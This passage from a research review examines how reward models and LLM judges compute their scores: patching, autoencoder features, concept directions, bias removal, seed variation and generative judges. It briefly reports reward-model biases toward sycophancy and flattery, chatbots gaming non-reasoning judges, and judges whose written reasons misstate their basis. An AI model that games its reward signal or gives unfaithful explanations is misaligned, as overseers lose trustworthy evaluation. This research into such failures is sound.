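To measure the effect, the researchers had each reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They counted how often the preferred response had more of a feature than the rejected one.

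| | GRM (Gemma) | FsfairX (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fixed | 21,500 (1.7%) | 1,900 (0.085%) |
| Preferred response longer | 54.85% → 51.71% | 63.19% → 63.35% |
| More paragraphs | 55.88% → 52.14% | 57.44% → 57.75% |
| More exclamation marks | 67.61% → 61.90% | 51.95% → 53.02% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 88.96% → 89.13% | 86.68% → 86.80% |

FsfairX, the Llama-based model, chose longer responses more often to begin with, and the correction did not change this. The same procedure found neurons in similar places in both models but changed the preferences of only one. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to fewer neurons being fixed in FsfairX. That is plausible, but without a run that fixes 1.7% of the neurons in both models, we can't separate the effect of the number of neurons from a difference in how the models use them. A simple length penalty reduced FsfairX's share of longer choices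 to 41.11%, so this preference can be changed from outside the network.

The experiment also doesn't show that early layers matter more than late ones. Testing that would require fixing the same number of neurons at different depths. A share close to 50% isn't necessarily ideal, since the longer response is sometimes better.

### What "early" and "late" refer to

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) gives the clearest account of how the early and late findings fit together. It studies two judges, which are language models fine-tuned to rate texts from 1 to 5. Themis is based on Llama 3 8B and Prometheus on Mistral 7B, and both have 32 layers. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert a set number of errors, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a misspelling, into summaries of news articles. Because they knew which tokens had changed, they could align the original and altered versions of each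 summary and patch between them more precisely than is possible with two unrelated responses.

They patched at two places in the text. Around the altered words, the MLPs had their largest effects in layers 0 to 5. In Themis, attention at the last token mattered mainly in layers 13 to 15, where it brought in information about the error from earlier in the text. The MLPs then turned this information into a rating, and the MLP in layer 31, the final layer, had the largest effect. This result is what attribution would lead us to expect, and the opposite of what Nadaf's patching showed for Skywork.

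In Themis, then, the network registers the words in early layers and writes the rating in late ones. A reward model could work the same way, in which case the late layers found by attribution and the early layers found by patching would be parts of one process. Shinoda and colleagues' early neurons need a further explanation, because they were recorded at the last token and not at particular words. Perhaps information about crude properties such as length reaches the last token within a few layers, while information about content errors reaches it only in the middle of the network.

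Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how early in the network a judge's verdict is determined. They replaced the judge's hidden state with its state on another input and found that the earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict was at a median depth of 0.58. They also applied the judge's own output layer to the intermediate states, much as Nadaf applied w, and this gave the final verdict only from a median depth of about 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, replacing the state worked at an earlier layer than applying the output layer. Their explanation is that a middle layer can hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but the output layer can't decode.

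Skywork's depth of 0.90 may need the same interpretation. It marks where the preference lines up with w, and the network may compute which response is better well before that. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that scalar reward models form the reward in middle layers, the best of which had a rank correlation of 0.355 with human labels, compared with 0.055 for the final score. However, the best of many layers will look good partly by luck, and a layer that predicts human preferences well isn't necessarily where the model computes its own score. The task seems to matter too. When judges rated a single answer, which is closer to what a reward model does, the decision formed at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0. The estimate of 0.58 is also rough, since the researchers tested only ten depths with a small sample of items per judge.

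Probes are even less suited to finding where the reward is computed. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) used a linear classifier to predict from a Llama model's hidden states whether its solutions to maths problems were correct. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer, so it didn't identify a particular location. Selecting neurons by activation size, as Tanwar and Atanasova did for helpfulness and harmlessness, could favour late layers if activations grow with depth.

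Location can also mean where fine-tuning changed a model. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the original, one layer at a time, while both read the same text. Copying around layer 8 of 16 increased the preference for human-approved responses the most. This design avoids having to match two different texts, but the study covered one pair of models and 80 preference pairs. Its finding that late layers had little effect is also puzzling, because copying the tuned model's complete hidden states after the last layer should reproduce most of that model's behaviour.

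Different methods sometimes agree on the location. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared five methods, including attribution, patching and probing, on one language model. Four placed all the relevant components in layers 17 to 35, and the fifth differed only in adding a group of MLPs in layers 8 to 11. When several methods agree, the location is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

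### Whether the location depends on the base model

Vasava and Jiang also ran their tests on the original Llama 3 8B. It already moved information to the last token in the same way as Themis, and its rating also settled late, at layer 28 compared with layer 26 in Themis. Fine-tuning mainly reduced the contribution of the MLPs below layer 15 at the last token. If preference training has a similar effect, two reward models built on the same base should compute their scores in roughly the same places, and much of the agreement between Skywork and ArmoRM could come from Llama 3.

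The Mistral-based judge, Prometheus, was broadly similar. Its rating settled at layer 25, and its last MLP also had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. Restoring the last MLP's original activity moved Themis's rating towards its original value, but moved Prometheus's rating away from its original value. A researcher who had studied only Themis could correctly predict that the last MLP would matter in Prometheus, but would get the direction of its effect wrong.

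Other studies of language models also mostly point to later layers, though model families differ. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the features separating high-scoring from low-scoring summaries were concentrated in later layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmlessness built up from about the middle layers of a Llama chat model, but only in roughly the last quarter of the layers in Qwen chat models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a compact group of components in the middle to late layers that evaluates text. In most of the architectures tested, these components were separate from those that do the network's other work, but in Gemma-3-12B they were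 entangled with those that handle world knowledge.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) retested a method that had located the attention heads responsible for bias late in the network. The heads were not concentrated late in any of the eight combinations of model, reference and labelling procedure tested, and in seven they were earlier than chance would predict. Two ways of choosing the reference had only two of their top ten heads in common. Claims about where a reward model computes its score could be just as sensitive to such choices.

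A fairer test for reward models would adapt Vasava and Jiang's design. Researchers could change one word in a response without changing its number of tokens, then patch each sublayer separately at the changed word and at the last token. Repeating this with the same responses on several Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would show whether both families carry out the steps in the same order, even if at different layers.

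## Features and concept directions across reward models

Two reward models may respond to the same things in a text, such as hedging or threats, even if they do so in different layers. To test this, researchers look for directions in each model's hidden states that represent these things, then check how the directions affect the output of its reward head. The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands of features that researchers must then name, or from pairs of texts that differ in one chosen respect.

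### How a feature gets a reward weight

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and c is a constant vector. Nadaf puts this sum into the formula for the score:

score ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + b.

The number w·dᵢ is the feature's reward weight. Suppose a feature for apologies has a weight of 0.5, and its activity is 4 in one response and 0 in another. The feature then accounts for 2 points of the difference between their scores. The weight doesn't measure how often the feature is active, so a feature with a large weight may still have little effect on most scores.

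The formula works best for an autoencoder trained on the last hidden state. If the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, later layers can also respond to the feature, and w·d does not include their effect. Nadaf's software includes this analysis, but Nadaf has not yet run it on a reward model.

A dictionary of features only fits the network it came from. Hidden states have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a direction from one model has no dot product with a state from the other. Even if the widths were equal, the two models' directions would need at least a rotation to line up.

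Dictionaries are easier to reuse across models that share a base. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied dictionaries trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to the instruction-tuned versions. Such a dictionary could probably also work on a reward model fine-tuned from the same base, provided the dictionary still reconstructs that model's hidden states accurately.

### What the autoencoders found

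By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, itself trained on part of HH-RLHF. Some features lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know". Others raised it for thanks or for conceding that the user was right, so adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer increased its score. When the researchers switched off the relevant features, much of this increase disappeared, and sometimes all of it. But the reward model was poor at telling good responses from bad ones, and the researchers examined only the 2,000 preference pairs with the widest score gaps, so some of these features may be peculiar to that model.

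Shi and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. For each feature, they added up its activity over the chosen responses (H⁺) and over the rejected ones (H⁻), then calculated

s = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C),

where C is the average of H⁺ + H⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest s, positive or negative, for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating.

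The label of the highest-ranked feature, number 1472, fits its s value of +0.59 poorly. That value means the feature was more active in the chosen responses, which are supposed to be the safer ones, but GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harm. Perhaps the feature responds to any mention of harmful subjects, including in refusals. Labels like this are an unreliable basis for matching features between two reward models.

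To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to corrupt the training data. They ranked the preference pairs by how strongly the features marked the chosen response as safer than the rejected one, swapped the labels of the top 5% and trained new reward models. The table shows these models' percentage accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Pairs with swapped labels | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
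|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The pairs selected using the features matter for safety but hardly at all for chat. This shows that the features track safety. Showing that the reward model computes its score from them would require an experiment that changes the features inside the network. A simple topic filter might have worked as well, since neither of the other two methods looks for safety content.

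The 3B result is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because the 3B and 1B models come from the same family and had the same training data. The dictionary has 16,384 features, eight times the width of the 1B model's hidden states, so it fits the 1B model, not the 3B model. If the same dictionary was used to rank the pairs for both models, the 3B result is evidence about the training data rather than about features inside the 3B model.

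*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* avoids the problem of later layers by removing them. Its reward model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model, passes the last token's state through a frozen autoencoder, and computes the reward directly from the resulting features. Each feature's weight in the reward is therefore known exactly. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of 0.00080, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088.

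SARM's developers multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while the other scores hardly changed. SARM's design guarantees part of this result, because changing a feature's weight can't affect the score of a response in which the feature is inactive. The result is therefore informative only about where the feature is active. Even that evidence is incomplete, because the "other" scores combined bad responses to safety prompts with responses to all other kinds of prompts, which could hide a rise in scores for the bad responses. The developers trained versions of SARM from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but compared only their accuracy, not their features.

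Liu and colleagues left the language model unchanged. They picked 128 features that were active more often in chosen responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They then measured how far the hidden state points along each feature's direction and trained a small network to turn the 256 measurements into a score. With Gemma 2 9B and about 1,000 training pairs per dataset, the network correctly predicted between 90.2% and 94.4% of preferences on three datasets about safety and truthfulness.

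However, random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points worse, and the full hidden state was as good or slightly better. The hidden states seem to contain so much information about these preferences that almost any 256 directions capture enough of it. Liu and colleagues also applied the procedure to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, making theirs the only one of these studies to cover two base families. But they selected new features for each model and didn't check whether the selections had anything in common.

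### Concept directions in Skywork and ArmoRM

Starting from named concepts makes it easier to compare models, because a researcher can use the same example texts in each. Nadaf did this with six concepts in Skywork and ArmoRM. For each concept, Nadaf averaged the difference in hidden state between positive and negative examples and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. The alignment is the cosine between v and w. Nadaf also added v to the hidden state, multiplied by values from −2 to 2, and measured the slope, which is the change in score per unit of v.

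| Concept | Skywork, alignment | Skywork, slope | ArmoRM, alignment | ArmoRM, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's score changed linearly as a concept direction v was added to its final hidden state. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents concepts such as agreement as linear directions, but the reward head is itself linear. Apart from the effect of the normalisation before the head, adding αv must change the score by α(w·v), where w is the head's weight vector, whatever concept v represents. The slope should then be a fixed multiple of the alignment between v and w, and in Skywork it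 is about 2.9 times the alignment for all six concepts. The slopes therefore add almost no evidence beyond the alignments.

The alignments are also hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions point towards higher reward in both models. Perhaps the positive examples differed from the negative ones in some other way, such as being longer or better written, and all six directions reflect that difference.

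ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundredth the size of Skywork's, but its scores are smaller by about the same factor. Dividing the slopes by each model's average score gap on helpfulness pairs gives 0.13 and 0.10 for helpfulness, and 0.16 and 0.04 for agreement. The difference in alignment doesn't depend on the scale. ArmoRM's largest alignment is 0.080, compared with 0.340 in Skywork, but both are well above the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions in a space this large.

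Averaging ArmoRM's 19 directions could by itself produce a difference this large. Suppose the 19 are equally long and mutually perpendicular, and that one has a cosine of 0.34 with agreement while the other 18 have a cosine of zero. Averaging divides the one direction's contribution by 19, but the average vector is shorter than the originals only by a factor of √19. The cosine therefore falls to 0.34/√19, or 0.078. So one of ArmoRM's 19 directions could be as closely aligned with agreement as Skywork's w.

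That scenario is rather artificial. Most of ArmoRM's ratings rise with verbosity, so their directions are probably related. If all 19 directions had a cosine of 0.34 with agreement and were otherwise unrelated, averaging them would raise the cosine to 0.84. Averaging can therefore hide or exaggerate an alignment.

The slopes suggest that the average is a poor substitute for ArmoRM's real reward direction. If the average were the right direction, the ratio of slope to alignment would be constant, as it is in Skywork. In ArmoRM the ratio ranges from about 0.05 to 0.10, though rounding may explain some of this variation. The average leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction. Nadaf's software can return the 19 directions separately, so the analysis would be easy to repeat on each one.

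### Bias probes with one to three pairs

Nadaf also tested both models with pairs of texts that differ mainly in style. Skywork scored an authoritative tone lower than a hedged one (d = −2.08) and formatted text lower than plain text (d = −0.95). ArmoRM scored the authoritative tone and the formatted text higher (d = 2.40 and 0.91). Both models scored flattering agreement with a false claim lower than an honest correction.

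The change of sign would be an important difference between the models, but each of these results comes from only two pairs of texts. The length test used three pairs and the repetition test one. The statistic d is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so two small changes of nearly the same size produce a huge d. For example, changes of −0.10 and −0.13 give −5.4. That may be why the values for flattery are as extreme as −5.82 and −11.92. A t-test would give the confidence results p-values of about 0.2 in each model, so even their signs are uncertain.

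The probe results also conflict with the concept directions. In Skywork, the directions for confidence, verbosity and agreement all point towards higher reward, but the probes for confidence, length and flattery all show lower scores. Since all three pairs conflict, it seems likely that the directions or the probes measure something other than what their names suggest. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, which is possible but seems less likely because it would explain only one of the three conflicts.

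### Removing a bias by removing a direction

Fein and colleagues used thousands of questions and five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series, which share a training procedure but have different bases: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are the Allen Institute's model, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the older DeBERTa model. For each bias, Fein and colleagues calculated a direction p of length 1 in each model by subtracting average hidden states, then removed it from the final hidden state:

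h′ = h − (p·h)p.

With a linear reward head, removing the p component from h is the same as removing it from w, because w·h′ = (w − (w·p)p)·h. So the correction can change the scores only if w has a component along p.

The table shows three biases before and after the correction, in percentage points. The length gap is how much more often the model prefers a correct maths answer to a wrong one when the correct answer is long-winded than when it is concise. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer opens with an expression of uncertainty. The position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions across the correct answer's possible positions, A to D.

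| Reward model | Length gap | Hedging penalty | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| DeBERTa | 34.2 → 0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |

Fein and colleagues classify all three biases as simple enough to correct with linear directions. The evidence is strongest for hedging, where the correction worked in every model. For length, it worked in four of the five models. The exception was Skywork's Llama model, even though it had the same training procedure as the two Qwen models. The position bias shrank a lot only in DeBERTa.

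The best strength for the correction also varied between models. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and measured how well a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model and from 0.07 to 0.15 in the smaller Qwen model, but lowered it in the two Llama models, from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10. Removing them at half strength left the first Llama model at 0.35 and raised the second to 0.33. The two Llama models come from different developers, so their shared base may explain why both did worse with full removal, though four models are too few to be sure.

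### Biases that resist correction

Sycophancy was much harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models preferred to agree with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement too, and sometimes increased sycophancy. On maths questions, the Allen Institute's model became more likely to accept wrong suggestions (from 76% to 89%) and much less likely to accept correct ones that would have fixed its own mistakes (from 96% to 28%). In four of the five models, a linear classifier could barely distinguish helpful from harmful agreement in the hidden states, which would explain why one direction can't separate them.

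Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to model style among the resistant biases. They calculated the probability of each of 4,800 responses under ten language models, compared each model's figure with those of the other nine, and correlated the difference with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, so this preference recurs across three kinds of base model.

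Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B. This is some evidence against the idea that reward models mainly favour text their own base model finds probable.

It is less clear that style resists correction. Fein and colleagues do not report rewards after removing a style direction, but they did test whether a classifier could still detect each bias after they removed one direction. For style, the classifier scored about 0.54 (0.5 is chance) in four of the five models. In three of the five, it scored lower for style than for length, which they call a simple bias. However, style was harder to detect before the removal.

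### How well the probes transfer

The probes transferred fairly well to new data within the same model. In DeBERTa, a length probe made from maths answers reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The hedging probe changed which response a model preferred in 257 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4).

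However, the direction of a bias can depend on the data. The newer models penalised long-winded maths answers, so the length probe was meant to raise the scores of long responses. On RewardBench 2, these models already scored longer responses higher, and in the Allen Institute's model the probe raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues see this as the intended correction, but the longer responses may not have been better.

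The practical gains were also uneven. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to maths questions, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built new length probes from such prompts instead of reusing the maths probes. The correction improved the chosen responses for four models and made them worse for the Allen Institute's model.

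Each probe was applied only to the model it came from, so these results, like those of Shinoda and colleagues' neuron edits, show how well a method generalizes across models. It would be easy to test directly whether the hedging probe transfers between the Skywork and Allen Institute models built on Llama 3.1 8B, because their hidden states have the same width and they started from closely related weights.

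### One dictionary for two models

For models with different bases, a crosscoder could do the matching. This is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two networks at once. Both networks read the same text, and the crosscoder calculates a single list of feature activities from their two hidden states. Each feature has a separate direction in each network, and the crosscoder uses these to rebuild both states:

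h_A ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ(A) + c_A and h_B ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ(B) + c_B.

The two networks, A and B, can have hidden states of different widths. If the direction dᵢ of a feature is long in both, both networks represent the feature. If it has almost no length in B, the feature appears to exist only in A. In a pair of reward models, each shared feature would have two reward weights, w_A·dᵢ(A) and w_B·dᵢ(B). After putting the scores on a common scale, researchers could check, for example, whether both models penalise the same hedging feature.

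Crosscoders tend to exaggerate the differences between two networks, A and B. Training usually limits the number of active features by penalising each feature's activity multiplied by the lengths of its directions. If a feature is weaker in B than in A, shrinking B's direction to zero can reduce the total loss, even though it makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The feature then looks exclusive to A when it isn't. Training can also split one shared concept into a feature for A and another for B. Fixing the number of active features instead of penalising their activity reduces these problems.

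None of these reward model studies used a crosscoder, and nobody seems to have published one trained on two reward models. One obstacle is that models from different families split text into different tokens, so their hidden states don't pair up token by token. Researchers could instead pair the states at the last token of each response, which are the ones the reward heads read. That would take a lot of text, because each response supplies only one pair of states. SARM's autoencoder, which also learned from one state per sequence, needed 50 million sequences. Because a crosscoder learns to rebuild hidden states rather than scores, it could also miss small components that have a large effect on the reward. Researchers could test for this by feeding the rebuilt states to each reward head and checking whether the scores stay the same.

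## How training method and form of output change the result

Two reward models with the same base and preference data can still differ because their developers chose different losses, trained different amounts of the network or gave the models different forms of output. Even two runs of one recipe differ, because a random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. A difference between models trained with different recipes is therefore weak evidence that the recipe matters, unless it is larger than the difference between reruns of the same recipe.

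### Random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much random seeds affect reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they trained each copy as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and one between an assistant's replies.

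The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet the models often preferred different responses. The table shows how often two of the largest models ranked the same response highest.

| Task | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 2 | 86% | 78% |
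| Summaries, best of 16 | 57% | 40% |
| Replies, best of 2 | 86% | 81% |
| Replies, best of 16 | 55% | 44% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed made two models disagree on one pair in seven. Changing the pretraining seed as well increased the disagreement, partly because it also changed which texts the model was pretrained on. Larger models weren't more repeatable. Among the smallest summary models, those with the same pretraining seed agreed on the best of 16 candidates in 70% of cases, compared with 57% among the largest.

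Some preferences did recur across seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Averaging the five models' scores didn't prevent the increase. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically that averaging removes independent errors but converges on whatever bias the models share. Agreement between seeds is good evidence that a training recipe reliably produces a preference, but not that people have it.

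In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads shared one frozen Gemma 2B model and were trained on the same data. Their scores for a single response still had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. These differences come entirely from the heads. All ten receive the same hidden states, so any finding about what those states contain applies to all of them. Some of the spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a head's scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss when training on pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

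Recent studies of language models suggest how much results can vary when training is rerun with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that rerunning one LoRA recipe with new seeds produced roughly twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the typical standard deviation between seeds on a measure of political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Researchers therefore can't use the variation measured for one recipe as an estimate for another, and most released reward models have no reruns from which to estimate it directly.

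### Reward heads and implicit rewards

Razin and colleagues investigated why implicit reward models often generalize worse than models with a head. They proved that, in a simplified case, an implicit model ranks pairs of tokens it hasn't seen in training with an accuracy of exactly 50%, however long it trains. The proof assumes that the hidden states are fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly.

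The reason lies in the final layer, which has a separate list of weights u for each token. For two tokens A and B after a prompt x,

ln π(A|x) − ln π(B|x) = (u_A − u_B)·h_x,

where h_x is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The loss for a training pair depends only on the weights of the two tokens in that pair, so the weights of all other tokens never change. Two unseen tokens start with equal implicit rewards and stay tied.

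With a reward head, by contrast, a training step on one pair changes the score of any other response by

Δr = η · g · h·(h_chosen − h_rejected),

where h is that response's hidden state, η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. If the new response has a hidden state like that of the chosen one, its score rises even if the two have no words in common. So the head can generalize to new wordings, provided the base model represents them similarly.

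To test this, Razin and colleagues trained reward models with a head and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the models with a head were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training must have shifted the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction. The result is consistent with the theory, because making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely in the same place.

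They also ran a more realistic comparison with six chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, training all the weights and using three seeds. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
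| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models sometimes do better. After training on chat, they were ten points better on maths and code, though Razin and colleagues don't explain why. They did rule out a popular explanation for the implicit models' weaknesses, that such models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a closed route through every point of a network, implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but couldn't produce any.

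If a researcher finds that a reward model with a head penalises hedging, an implicit model trained on the same pairs might penalise only the hedging phrases in its training data, so the finding needs testing with several wordings. Exhaustive token search looks especially risky for implicit models, because a token's rank may depend on whether it appeared in the preference data. Findings about w have no direct counterpart in an implicit model, because its reward adds up a term for every token in the response, each with its own u, and subtracts the same sum for the reference model.

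### Reward models that write a judgment

Some reward models are language models that judge responses in words. In the simplest version, the model answers whether a response is good, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about reward heads also hold for this version. That makes sense because the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are (u_Yes − u_No)·h, so the difference between the weights for "Yes" and "No" takes the place of w.

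Judges that output only a rating are similar, with one list of weights per digit. Vasava and Jiang compared two of these judges, Themis and Prometheus, which have different base models. Of eight kinds of error, both gave the lowest ratings to wrong names and reversed meanings, typically 2 out of 5 from Themis and 1 from Prometheus. The judges were less alike in which attention heads affected the rating. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30% of the heads that noticeably changed the rating when switched off. In Prometheus, these heads were more spread out, with 40% in layers 10 to 15.

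The format of the verdict can also matter. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe work by Feldhus and colleagues that found one shared evaluator inside judges, feeding separate and fragile branches for different output formats. If that holds generally, a finding about the evaluator could still apply when the format changes, but a finding about one of the branches would not.

A judge's verdict may also leave out much of what its hidden states contain. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6%. The probes' accuracy fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. When judges rated one answer at a time against a rubric, probes had no advantage. Haldar and colleagues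 found that probes using a few dozen autoencoder features usually agreed with experts better than the judges' own scores did. So even when two judges encode quality the same way, their verdicts may differ.

Models that write out their reasoning before the verdict are harder to compare with a scalar reward model because the score depends on generated text, which can change from one sample to the next. Researchers can still examine the hidden state just before the verdict, but by then the critique is part of the model's input, so attribution might find only the components that copy the critique's conclusion. As a result, the reward weight of a feature, the alignment of a concept with w and the depth at which the score gap forms lose their usual meaning. Interventions and tests of what a model rewards carry over more easily if researchers average the verdict over several samples.

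A judge's written reasons can be misleading, so they aren't a reliable substitute for interpretability. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same summaries with correct source labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted towards the labels. Making judges write down and lock their evidence before scoring reduced the effect considerably.

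Correct verdicts can also come with poor reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the probability of a flawed critique alongside a correct verdict was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning reward model and 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures may be too high, because the test compared critiques with human ones and could count a valid reason as a flaw if no human had mentioned it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a training signal that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons match human reasons, so a correct verdict with entirely wrong reasons scores zero. Two generative reward models with the same accuracy could therefore differ in their reasons because only one had this kind of training.

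*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests looking for a generative reward model's counterpart of w in the hidden state before the model writes any reasoning. In ordinary language models, a linear probe on that state could predict the final answer, and steering along the probe's direction changed the answer. If generative reward models also encode their verdict this early, researchers could compare the probe's direction for the verdict with the reward head of a scalar model trained from the same base.

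*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that chatbots trained with reasoning judges differ substantially from those trained with non-reasoning judges. The non-reasoning judges kept giving the chatbots trained with them higher scores, while a gold-standard judge began to score those chatbots lower.

### Reward models that score each step

For maths and other reasoning tasks, some reward models score every step of a solution. Razin and colleagues point out that a model with a linear head can do this by applying w to the hidden state at the end of each step. Attribution and concept directions still make sense, but separately for each step. If the overall score is the lowest step score, the components that matter could change from one solution to the next.

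Findings from ordinary reward models may transfer poorly to reward models that score each step, because ordinary models' outputs in the middle of a response are largely incoherent. There seems to be no published interpretability study of a step-scoring reward model. The closest work, *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), studies the language models that write the steps. It trains an autoencoder to represent a whole step, and a linear probe on the autoencoder's features can recover properties such as the step's length. The same tool could show whether a reward model penalises a wrong step for its error or for something superficial like its length.

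### How much of the network changes

Developers can train only the reward head, train small additions to the weights with LoRA, or train all the weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A have a width of 16, they contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

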